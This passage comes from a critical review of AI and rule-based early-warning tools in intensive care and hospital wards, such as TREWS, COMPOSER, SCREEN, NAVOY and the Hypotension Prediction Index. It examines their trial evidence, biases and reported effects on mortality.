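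Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without. The published percentages imply a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the investigators say the trial was too small to determine whether better adherence saved lives. Even if complete care lowered a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, a very large effect, giving it to 5.6 more patients per 100 would prevent only about 0.6 deaths per 100.

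### NAVOY: a randomised test of accuracy

NAVOY Sepsis is a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis every hour from 20 routine variables, including vital signs, blood results and the use of vasopressors. The Swedish company AlgoDx developed it with a statistician from Uppsala University. In *41st International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, a collection of conference abstracts, Sjövall and Persson (2022) report a trial at Skåne University Hospital in Malmö. The trial randomised 305 ICU patients to sepsis alerts or standard care between December 2020 and September 2021. The algorithm also ran in the standard-care group, with its predictions hidden.

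This trial's main aim was to measure the accuracy of the predictions, although it looks like a trial of whether alerts help patients. Visible alerts make accuracy hard to judge because, if an alert leads staff to treat a patient who then never develops sepsis, a useful warning counts as a false one. Hiding the predictions in one group avoids this problem.

Three hours before the onset of sepsis, NAVOY had a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 78% and an accuracy of 79%. Accuracy, the share of predictions that were correct, can be misleading. If 20% of patients develop sepsis, software that never sends an alert would be 80% accurate. At that rate, NAVOY's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 48%.

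The abstract has no results on treatment, length of stay or deaths. This gap matters for the economic model of NAVOY discussed later. With about 150 patients in each group, the trial was too small to measure a realistic effect on deaths.

*A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* (Persson, Östling and colleagues, 2021) describes the algorithm's development and reports a headline AUROC of 0.90, calculated on data used during development. On held-back test data from only 95 ICU stays, the AUROC was 0.84.

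NAVOY needs four hours of data, so it can warn three hours ahead only if sepsis begins at least seven hours after admission. In the patient records that Persson and colleagues used, half of the sepsis cases began within 4.3 hours of admission, so a three-hour warning would have been impossible for most patients with sepsis.

Persson and colleagues also found that only 1% of the patients with sepsis had received antibiotics by its onset, and they take this as proof that doctors need an early-detection system. But they had excluded anyone who received antibiotics before reaching the ICU. The Vanderbilt trial did not exclude such patients, and almost half of its patients were on antibiotics when the software first detected the criteria. Developers who exclude patients whom staff have already recognised will overestimate how much staff can learn from the alert.

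### A few minutes' warning of low blood pressure

Low blood pressure is easier to study than sepsis because a monitor shows exactly when it begins. The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, uses the pressure waveform from a catheter in an artery to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A high score means that mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is likely to fall below 65 mmHg soon.

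*Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* tested the index in 41 ICU patients with COVID-19, who had a median of 21 episodes of low blood pressure each. At a threshold of 90, the index had a sensitivity of 91% and a positive predictive value of 69%, far better than the sepsis alerts. But the median time from warning to event was 3.9 minutes. An anaesthetist already beside the patient in an operating theatre can act in that time, but an ICU nurse with a second patient may not be able to, especially if someone has to prepare a drug.

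It is also unclear how much the index adds to the blood pressure reading itself, since a pressure just above 65 is already a warning. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) note that researchers dispute the reliability of earlier validation studies, so they compared the index with simple pressure thresholds during surgery.

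HYPE-2, a trial led from Amsterdam, followed patients through planned heart surgery and the ICU stay after it. Staff started treatment when the index reached 75 and used a flowchart to find the cause. The registry entry, AMC-UvA's *Hypotension Prediction 2 Study in Cardiac Surgery and Postoperative ICU Admission* (2023), lists Edwards as a collaborator.

The strict protocol was a response to an earlier trial in which the index made no overall difference. *Does HPI with diagnostic guidance affect severity of hypotension*, an entry in the Dutch registry Onderzoek met Mensen, reports that the index group in that trial had less low blood pressure when the analysis covered only episodes in which clinicians intervened. This is weak evidence, because clinicians chose when to intervene and may have chosen differently in the two groups.

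*Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning Tool With Treatment Protocol* (2025), the published report of HYPE-2, examines the effect on low blood pressure. Blood pressure reflects a patient's condition more directly than a process measure such as the time to antibiotics, but it is not a measure of survival or recovery. The best evidence on whether preventing short drops in pressure helps patients comes from surgery.

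*Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 patients having lung surgery, in which the group treated according to the index had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure. Kidney injury, one of the harms that doctors hope to prevent, occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without it. These results are compatible with anything from about 5 fewer cases per 100 patients to 10 more. *Hemodynamic management guided by the hypotension prediction index* (HYT Group, 2025) reports a trial in abdominal surgery at 28 hospitals, which also found no significant difference in kidney injury or other complications.

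PRETREAT came closest to ruling out a benefit, but in this trial anaesthetists set each patient's blood pressure goal according to the predicted risk of low pressure, rather than acting on minute-by-minute warnings. *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025) reports that six months later, average disability on a scale from 0 to 100 (higher is worse) was 17.7 with this approach and 18.2 with standard care. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) for this 0.5-point improvement ran from 1.9 points better to 0.9 worse, so an average benefit of more than about 2 points is unlikely. None of the 23 secondary outcomes differed significantly.

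These were surgical patients, whose low blood pressure often comes from the anaesthetic and passes quickly. In an ICU, low blood pressure may be a sign of sepsis or a failing heart. An early warning could be more valuable there if it led staff to the cause, or less valuable because raising the pressure does not cure either condition.

### Trials in progress

The newer ICU trials of the index will not settle this, because they too measure blood pressure. Edwards Lifesciences' *The HPI Care Trial* describes a study of 350 patients at one hospital, which tests whether the index reduces the time patients spend with low blood pressure after heart surgery, in the operating room and then in the ICU. The company's registry entry, *HPI (Hypotension Prediction Index) Care Trial*, last updated in June 2025, gives November 2025 as the completion date. Veeva's *goal directed therapy following cardiac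 surgery* lists a pilot trial that uses the index to guide treatment in the ICU after similar operations.

Another trial uses the index during slow dialysis, which can lower blood pressure by removing fluid. It enrolled its first patient in October 2025 and is due to finish in December 2026, according to Syfrah. Its main outcome is the time-weighted average of low pressure, which is how far the pressure was below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole session, with time above 65 counted as zero. A patient who spends 30 minutes of a five-hour session at 55 mmHg and the rest at 65 or above would score 1 mmHg.

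The ACTiVE trial tested closed-loop ventilation, in which the ventilator adjusts its own settings instead of warning staff and waiting for them to respond. This method was safe but gave patients no extra days off the ventilator, according to PHSA's *CCR2026 Trial Update* (2026). Slow or missing responses from staff are therefore not the only obstacle to better outcomes.

Models can also advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment. MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* describes a plan to randomise 1,000 patients in medical ICUs at community hospitals to care with or without advice from a large language model. The main outcome is a combined measure of medical errors. Staff will know which patients have the advice, which could affect how they record or judge errors. The trial is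 large for this field, but if 15% of patients die with usual care, mortality would have to fall by about 6 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

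## Hospital-wide sepsis alerts: TREWS, COMPOSER and SCREEN

Three of the most prominent studies of sepsis alerts took place mainly outside intensive care. TREWS monitored patients throughout five hospitals, COMPOSER ran in two emergency departments, and SCREEN tested alerts on ordinary wards. Each study included thousands of patients and reported a relative reduction in deaths of 15% to 19%.

These results also influence what people believe about alerts in ICUs. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, cites TREWS as rare prospective evidence that an AI alert can improve outcomes. But the results may not carry over, because staff are less likely to learn something new from an alert in an ICU than on a ward or in an emergency department. The alerts may affect intensive care more directly by changing which patients arrive there and how ill they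 are.

### TREWS: prompt responses compared with slow ones

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, uses machine learning to look for signs of sepsis in patients' electronic health records. Suchi Saria's team at Johns Hopkins developed it, and Bayesian Health, a company she founded, sells it. When the software flags a patient, a doctor or other senior clinician opens the alert and records whether they agree that the patient may have sepsis. At one community hospital, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS ran in the emergency department, on the wards and in the ICU. It replaced a pop-up alert that required two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ failure.

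The mortality result for TREWS comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues, which *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) assesses in detail. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. This relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%) implies adjusted death rates of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

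All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow or absent ones. It has no comparison group without TREWS, and some doctors would have recognised sepsis just as quickly on their own.

The patients whose alerts doctors confirmed quickly probably also differed from the rest. A patient with a fever, a cough and low blood pressure is easy to diagnose, so the doctor confirms the alert at once. An elderly patient who is only confused and weak may have sepsis, a stroke or a drug reaction, and the doctor may dismiss the alert or wait for test results. If patients with vague symptoms are also more likely to die, prompt confirmation will look protective even if it has no effect.

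A hypothetical group of 1,000 flagged patients shows how large this bias could be. Half have clear symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and half have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 70% of the clear cases and 40% of the vague ones. Prompt confirmation does not affect survival in this example.

| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
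| Clear symptoms | 350 patients, 35 deaths | 150 patients, 15 deaths |
| Vague symptoms | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| All | 550 patients, 75 deaths (13.6%) | 450 patients, 75 deaths (16.7%) |

Mortality is 18% lower with prompt confirmation, almost exactly what the TREWS study found, although the alerts saved nobody.

Staffing could have a similar effect. On a crowded night with too few doctors, alerts are confirmed late, and blood tests, fluids, transfers and other care are delayed too. Patients whose alerts were confirmed late would then do worse partly because all of their care was slower.

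Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, and they describe the result as an association. The adjustment helps, and some bias could make a fast response look less effective, since doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. But hospital records contain little about how puzzling the patient seemed or how busy the doctor was. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias for these reasons, the worst rating among the three non-randomised studies in their review.

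Prompt confirmation could save lives most obviously by speeding up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when staff addressed the TREWS alert promptly. If that gap explained the whole difference in deaths, each hour saved would reduce mortality by nearly 2 percentage points. This is far more believable than the 10 points an hour needed to explain the result of the San Francisco trial of InSight in the same way. However, a doctor who thinks a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, so the timing doesn't show that the alert caused either.

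Even if the association were entirely causal, the benefit per monitored patient would be small. If clinicians went from promptly confirming none of the 6,877 alerts to promptly confirming all of them, a 3.3 percentage point reduction in mortality would save about 227 lives, or one for every 2,600 patients monitored.

### How the TREWS result is reported

Many accounts leave out the comparison. In announcing that it would expand its use of the system, Cleveland Clinic (2025) said that the model's accuracy and high adoption by staff "led to an 18% relative reduction in mortality". 24x7 Magazine's *FDA approves AI early warning system hospital sepsis detection* attributes an 18% reduction in sepsis mortality to the system itself, based on data from "dozens of hospitals". *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls the study a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality.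 Bayesian Health is more careful in its own summary, reported by Healthcare Dive, which says that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts in time.

In 2026 TREWS became the first continuous AI sepsis monitor cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. According to Medical Device Network, the clearance was based on the 2022 study. Bayesian Health said it expected Medicare to approve an extra payment to hospitals that use the device, starting in October 2026. This payment would help a hospital's budget but not reduce the cost of care.

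Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection* (2025) reports detection results from a pilot with more than 3,330 patients at one Cleveland Clinic hospital in 2024 and early 2025. Compared with the older tools, TREWS produced a tenth as many false alerts, identified 46% more cases and flagged seven times as many patients before they received antibiotics. Fewer false alerts would help staff. If the extra cases are mild, they would distort any later before-and-after comparison of sepsis mortality.

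### COMPOSER: a model that can decline to answer

The University of California San Diego built COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. Every hour, it combines vital signs and laboratory results with the patient's age, sex, other illnesses and medicines.

Most models score every patient, however unusual the data. COMPOSER first uses a method called conformal prediction to check whether a patient's data resemble its training records. If they differ too much, for example because of a typing error or an unusual illness, the software marks the case "indeterminate" and does not send an alert. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) designed the method to reduce false alarms and describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. However, an unusual patient can also have sepsis, and staff then have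 to notice it without an alert from COMPOSER.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied what happened after two San Diego emergency departments switched the alerts on in December 2022. The alerts used a threshold set for 80% sensitivity. In earlier testing, the positive predictive value at that threshold was 20.1%, so about four alerts in five were false, even though the AUROC was about 0.94 and the model withheld predictions for unfamiliar cases.

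The alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's record. It gave the main reasons for the score and asked the nurse to choose one of three answers: no infection suspected, sepsis care already under way, or will notify the doctor immediately. The software did not send an alert if staff had already started the standard package of sepsis care. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses closed 5.9% of alerts without an answer. In more than half of cases, they said they would notify the doctor.

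### What would have happened without COMPOSER

The study compares 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the switch with 1,152 from the five months after it. The middle column below is a forecast of what would have happened in those five months without the alerts.

| Outcome | Before | Forecast without alerts (95% interval) | Observed with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
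| Full package of sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3–84.4%) | 84.6% |
| Transfer to an ICU | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2%) | 31.8% |
| Days alive and out of the ICU, out of 30 | 25.4 | 25.1 (24.6–25.6) | 25.6 |

The reported reduction of 17%, or 1.9 percentage points, is the gap between the forecast and observed death rates. Boussina and colleagues equate this to 22 extra survivors. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, so more than half of the reported benefit comes from the forecast that mortality would have risen. A simple comparison of the two observed rates is compatible with a range from 2.7 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 1.1 more.

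Boussina and colleagues made the forecast with a Bayesian structural time-series model, which represents each month's death rate as the sum of a drifting trend, the effects of measured factors and random noise. The measured factors included patients' age, sex, other illnesses, COVID-19 status and organ failure at the start, as well as the season and how busy the departments were. They fitted the model to data from the months before the switch, then used it to project the death rate forward.

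A forecast above the earlier average is reasonable, since the alerts ran from December to April and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter. But the model had only about 23 monthly figures to estimate the trend, seasonal variation and other effects. Its winter figures came from the COVID-19 pandemic, at the start of 2021 and the following winter. If those winters were unusually deadly in ways that the COVID-19 variable did not capture, the model would have predicted too many deaths for the next one.

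The published forecast interval, 9.8% to 13.0%, also looks too narrow. Even if the forecast of 11.4% were exactly right, chance alone would make the death rate among 1,152 patients vary between about 9.6% and 13.2%. The interval should be wider than that range because it should also allow for errors in the forecast. With a wider interval, a rate of 9.5% might no longer be unusual.

Sepsis diagnoses also rose, from about 216 patients per 30 days before the switch to 238 after it, calculated from the published counts. The definition of sepsis required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so an alert can add to the count by leading staff to order them. If the roughly 110 extra patients had all had mild sepsis and survived, they would account for the whole fall in mortality from 10.3% to 9.5%. There is no direct sign of this, because organ failure scores and lactate, a blood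 marker of poor circulation, were about the same in both periods. A winter increase in infections could also explain the extra patients.

The changes in care seem too small to have saved 22 lives. The share of patients who received antibiotics on time was 1.8 points above the forecast, which amounts to about 21 people if the figure applies to all 1,152 patients. The share who received the full package was 5 points higher, or about 58 people. If only those 58 patients benefited, the package would have to have lowered their risk of death by nearly 40 percentage points. Some other patients may have been treated sooner without crossing the time limit, which would make the required reduction smaller, though still large.

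Boussina and colleagues point out that patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses chose to notify the doctor. For one example patient, their model predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse notified the doctor and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse suspected no infection. This comparison has the same flaw as the TREWS study. Nurses choose to notify the doctor when a patient looks infected, and those patients get antibiotics sooner anyway.

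Deaths fell significantly at one of the two hospitals, a "safety net" hospital that treats many poorer patients, but not at the other, which takes the most complex cases. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the second hospital may have had other illnesses that earlier treatment could not overcome. If they are right, the benefit may be smaller in ICUs, which treat more of these patients. They also warn that staff may have worked more carefully because they knew someone was watching, and that the effect could fade.

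Boussina and colleagues report that the hospitals ran no other quality improvement programmes during the period. But the launch included training, staff surveys and regular feedback to nurses. Both emergency departments used the alerts, so the study had no concurrent controls. It also did not examine patients who received an alert without having sepsis, some of whom may have had unnecessary antibiotics. Boussina and colleagues call for multicentre randomised trials.

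The developers have since tried to reduce false alerts. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a version that uses a large language model when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain range. The language model checks whether the patient is more likely to have sepsis or a condition that can resemble it, such as heart failure, a blood clot in the lung or alcohol withdrawal.

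### SCREEN: three signs and a required response

SCREEN tested a much simpler alert in a much larger randomised trial. The alert used qSOFA, a rule based on three signs a nurse can check without a blood test: systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or less, at least 22 breaths a minute, and reduced alertness. The software sent an alert if staff recorded two of the three within 12 hours.

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, set out a demanding response to alerts. The bedside nurse got a message to notify the medical team and record that a doctor had received the warning. The doctor got a message to assess the patient and record whether the signs fitted sepsis, and it kept returning until the doctor answered. The charge nurse received an alert on a mobile device. Managers could see how often and how quickly each ward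 responded, and received a report every two weeks.

The SCREEN trial ran at five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the wards began with the alerts hidden and groups of five wards switched them on in random order. ICUs and emergency departments did not take part. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 60,055 patients. The figures below come from an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews.

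| Outcome | Alerts hidden (30,613 patients) | Alerts shown (29,442 patients) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| ICU admission | 5.1% | 6.0% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| Vasopressors | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.93 (0.84–1.03) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
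| New dialysis or similar treatment | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Median hospital stay | 3.9 days | 3.7 days | Shorter (p < 0.001) |

The ratios for deaths and vasopressors are relative risks, and the others are odds ratios. *C. difficile* is a gut infection that often follows antibiotics.

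The unadjusted death rates were almost identical, but the adjusted analysis found 15% fewer deaths with the alerts. The reported number needed to treat is 206 (confidence interval 140 to 425), or about 5 lives saved per 1,000 patients. The analysis therefore implies that about 3.7% of the patients with alerts would have died without them.

An unadjusted comparison would make the alerts look worse than they were. Most patients with alerts came later in the trial, when COVID-19 had spread. In the group with alerts, 11.8% of patients had a COVID-19 diagnosis on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more had weakened immune systems. The adjusted analysis accounts for the time period, so it draws on comparisons between wards with alerts and wards still without them in the same months. Because wards received the alerts in random order, these comparisons are much fairer than a before-and-after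 study.

The pandemic makes even these comparisons less reliable, because it did not affect all wards equally. Some became temporary ICUs, and the investigators excluded their data for those periods. If COVID-19 patients went disproportionately to certain wards, adjusting for the month would not fully correct for this. The benefit appears only after adjustment, so an error of half a percentage point in the expected death rate would be enough to remove it.

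The same trial, using similar adjustments, also found that more patients needed dialysis, more had an emergency call for cardiac arrest and more developed *C. difficile*. These results are possible harms if the adjustment worked. Attributing the extra dialysis to the pandemic means accepting that the adjustment failed for dialysis, in which case it could have failed for deaths too. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary of the trial, says that the extra emergency calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests, and that changes in antibiotic use might explain the extra dialysis and infections.

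In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician interprets the harms as signs of overtreatment and calls the mortality benefit minuscule. "Minuscule" is too strong if the adjusted estimate is right, because saving one patient in 206 would be a large benefit from an on-screen message. The article also gives a crude number needed to treat of 1,000, but no such number exists because the crude death rate was very slightly higher with the alerts. Its criticism of the outcome measure is stronger, because the trial counted only deaths in hospital. Patients who died a week after going home counted as survivors. Stays were slightly shorter with the alerts, so a few deaths may have occurred after discharge instead of in hospital and gone uncounted.

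The alerts did change care. Among patients who met the rule, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alerts were visible, compared with 6.8% when they were hidden. Lactate testing was also more common with visible alerts (14.2% versus 10.3%). These changes are small relative to the reported benefit. One life saved per 206 patients means about 143 lives saved in the group with alerts. In that group, 4,299 patients met the rule, so the alerts would have had to save one in every 30 of them, including those who had no infection or were already receiving treatment. Closer attention from nurses and doctors could explain part of the benefit, but the trial did not measure that attention.

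The SCREEN result most relevant to intensive care is that ICU admissions did not clearly change. The crude rate rose from 5.1% to 6.0%, but the adjusted odds ratio was 1.03. COMPOSER did not clearly change ICU transfers either. The SCREEN rule would be of little use in an ICU, because sedation alone reduces alertness and many patients there have low blood pressure or breathe fast. It would probably fire for most ICU patients, as the SIRS rule did at Vanderbilt.

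### Whether a more complex model adds anything

The three reported reductions in deaths are similar: 18.7% for TREWS, 17% for COMPOSER and 15% for SCREEN, which used a rule that a nurse could apply with a watch and a blood pressure cuff. The studies' designs and patients differ too much to rank the systems. Of the three, only SCREEN, the simplest, was tested in a randomised trial, so there is no good evidence that a complex model saves more lives. A better model could still spare staff many false alerts, which matters because staff may stop responding if too many alerts are false.

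Taj and colleagues describe a trial in Thailand in which a tertiary hospital's emergency department randomised its shifts to either a machine-learning alert on a shared screen or a conventional rule-based alert. The machine-learning model had an AUROC of 0.93, well above that of the standard scores.

| | Rule-based alert (318 patients) | Machine-learning alert (256 patients) | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
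| Antibiotics within one hour | 60.1% | 68.4% | 0.04 |
| Antibiotics within three hours | 89.0% | 94.5% | 0.02 |
| Median time to antibiotics | 50 minutes | 46 minutes | |

The typical patient was treated four minutes sooner. The shares of patients treated within one hour and within three hours improved more, and those who would otherwise have waited longest may have benefited most. But the published p value for the one-hour result probably makes little or no allowance for clustering by shift, because a standard test that treats all 574 patients as independent gives almost the same value. If clustering were accounted for, the result might no longer be significant. Taj and colleagues have some concerns about bias, partly because the groups were of unequal size and staff knew which alert they had. The trial was also far too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

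A sepsis alert can save little time in emergency departments that already treat most patients within an hour. The same model might save more time in a slower hospital, or less in an ICU where half the patients are on antibiotics before the alert fires.

Taj and colleagues found four studies of AI sepsis alerts in live use outside closed ICUs: the TREWS and COMPOSER studies, the Thai trial, and a trial of the Epic Sepsis Model that also sent messages to pharmacists. All four reported faster or more complete care. Only the TREWS and COMPOSER studies reported fewer deaths, and neither was randomised.

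Pooled results from randomised trials are less certain. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven trials of any type of sepsis alert, with 3,409 patients who had sepsis. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18, so the alerts might have prevented many deaths or caused some. Patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner and left hospital about a quarter of a day earlier, but both differences could be due to chance. The search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN appeared. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that guideline writers should reconsider recommending sepsis screening.

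By contrast, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), which was not limited to randomised trials, found a relative risk of death of 0.78 with electronic alerts (interval 0.67 to 0.92). The two estimates are similar, but the second looks much more certain because it draws on more studies, not because those studies are more reliable. In the SCREEN protocol, Arabi and colleagues noted that most earlier studies were before-and-after comparisons and many reported large falls in mortality after only modest improvements in care. They suspected that the alerts had added milder cases to the count.

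## Deterioration alerts on ordinary wards and their effect on ICU transfers

Deterioration alerts flag ward patients who may soon die, have a cardiac arrest or need intensive care, whatever the cause. A rapid-response team usually then visits the patient and can have them moved to the ICU. A ward alert can therefore change who is in the ICU, even if the software never scores a patient there.

### What a ward alert does to the ICU

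Moving a patient to intensive care earlier can save a life if the patient needs something the ward can't provide, such as a ventilator, and would otherwise wait hours for it. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* (Mann, Good and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation based on 174,632 stays in 21 Californian hospitals. The simulation suggested that moving the most severely ill patients early could reduce deaths without worsening other outcomes.

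Earlier transfers also fill beds. If the ICU is full, another patient has to wait or go back to a ward sooner than planned.

An alert can make an ICU's results look better without helping anyone. Suppose an ICU admits 100 ward patients a month, of whom 20 die, and the average stay is five days. After the hospital introduces an alert, staff also send 25 patients who are less sick and would all have recovered on the ward, and each stays two days. If outcomes and stays for the original 100 don't change, mortality among these admissions falls from 20% to 16% and the average stay falls from 5 days to 4.4.

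| | Without alert | With alert |
|---|---|---|
| ICU admissions | 100 | 125 |
| Deaths in the ICU | 20 | 20 |
| ICU mortality | 20% | 16% |
| Mean ICU stay | 5.0 days | 4.4 days |
| ICU bed days used | 500 | 550 |

The ICU mortality rate falls by a fifth and the average stay by 12%, but the same 20 patients die and the unit needs 10% more bed days.

An alert can also save lives while raising the ICU's mortality rate. If it leads ward staff to treat 20 of the original 100 patients so well that they no longer need intensive care, and one of those 20 would otherwise have died, the ICU admits 80 patients and 19 die. Its mortality rises to 24%. A fair test of a ward alert therefore counts deaths among all the ward's patients, wherever they die.

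### Kaiser Permanente: a nurse checks the alert first

The largest study of this kind comes from Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in Northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes Kaiser's system, Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, the system uses a logistic regression to estimate the risk that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to the ICU within 12 hours. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and time already spent in hospital.

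The model sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk reaches 8%, so about eleven in twelve patients right at the threshold will not deteriorate within the prediction window. It has an AUROC of 0.82, detects 49% of deteriorating patients and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Many of the ICU models described earlier have higher reported accuracy.

Specially trained nurses working remotely receive the alert, and ward staff don't see the score. The remote nurses review the patient's chart and contact the rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor, who can start treatment, arrange a transfer to the ICU or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurses then follow the patient and check that the hospital keeps to the programme's standards. Hospitals using the programme had rapid-response nurses on duty day and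 night who had no regular patients of their own.

After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the programme at the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019. The three hospitals with the most expected events went first, in random order. Kaiser ordered the remaining 16 by geography and the availability of training teams, so most of the rollout was not randomised.

Escobar drew the comparison group from hospitals that did not yet have the programme, using patient records to work out who would have triggered an alert. This group had 28,462 stays, compared with 15,487 under the programme. Some of the comparison stays came from the year before the first hospital started the programme. Escobar counted every patient who crossed the alert threshold, whether or not anyone responded, which avoids the main flaw in the TREWS study.

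Before adjustment, 15.8% of patients under the programme died within 30 days of the alert, versus 20.4% of the comparison group. Fewer were admitted to the ICU (17.7% versus 20.9%), and survivors had shorter hospital stays (an average of 6.5 days versus 7.2). The table gives the adjusted ratios, including those for ward patients who never reached the alert threshold.

| Outcome, with the programme against without it | Reached the threshold | Never reached it |
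|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| ICU admission within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Rate of discharge from hospital (above 1 means a shorter stay) | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

The right-hand column is a useful check because it covers patients who never triggered an alert, and an alert cannot directly help them. Their mortality hardly changed, so a general improvement in ward care is unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. There is also no sign that attention to alerted patients led to more deaths among the others. However, ICU admissions fell by 6% among patients without an alert and by 9% among those with one, so most of that fall probably had a cause other than the alerts.

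Escobar estimates that the programme prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 ward stays (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8), or about one for every 330 patients monitored. The paper also gives a total of 520 deaths prevented a year, but at that rate the total for the 153,000 ward stays a year it cites would be about 460. A total of 520 would require about 173,000 stays a year, which would include patients admitted straight to the ICU.

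Two findings support a real benefit. The groups had almost the same average severity score on admission (97.8 and 98.3), so the alerts do not seem to have brought in milder cases. Deaths in hospital and deaths within 30 days also fell by the same number of percentage points. If hospitals had simply sent dying patients home sooner, deaths in hospital would have fallen more than deaths within 30 days.

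It is less clear how the programme could have saved these lives. A relative risk of 0.84 means it prevented about one in six deaths among alerted patients. Yet Escobar found no clinically significant change in treatments, vital-sign measurements or decisions about resuscitation. Patients under the programme were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but that does not explain why fewer of them died. Treatment may have started sooner in ways the records did not capture. Escobar also accepts that a broader change in hospital culture may have produced the better outcomes.

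Mortality after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals, but most steeply at some that had only just started the programme. It fell from about 20% to 11% at the six hospitals that started from mid-November 2018 onwards, and from 21% to 16% at the first five to start (calculated from the published rounded rates). This is puzzling because new programmes seldom work best in their first weeks, especially in winter.

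Incomplete follow-up may explain part of this. The analysis counted patients with missing outcomes as survivors, and the study ended in February 2019, when all 19 hospitals had the programme. If follow-up ended then too, any deaths missed in the final month were all in the programme's group. That month contained only a small share of the 15,487 stays, so the missed deaths can't explain most of the overall benefit.

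The confidence interval for deaths is also probably too narrow. To calculate it, Escobar resampled patients within each hospital but kept the same 19 hospitals every time. This leaves out much of the uncertainty about whether other hospitals would see the same effect.

### Cardiac arrests on Korean wards

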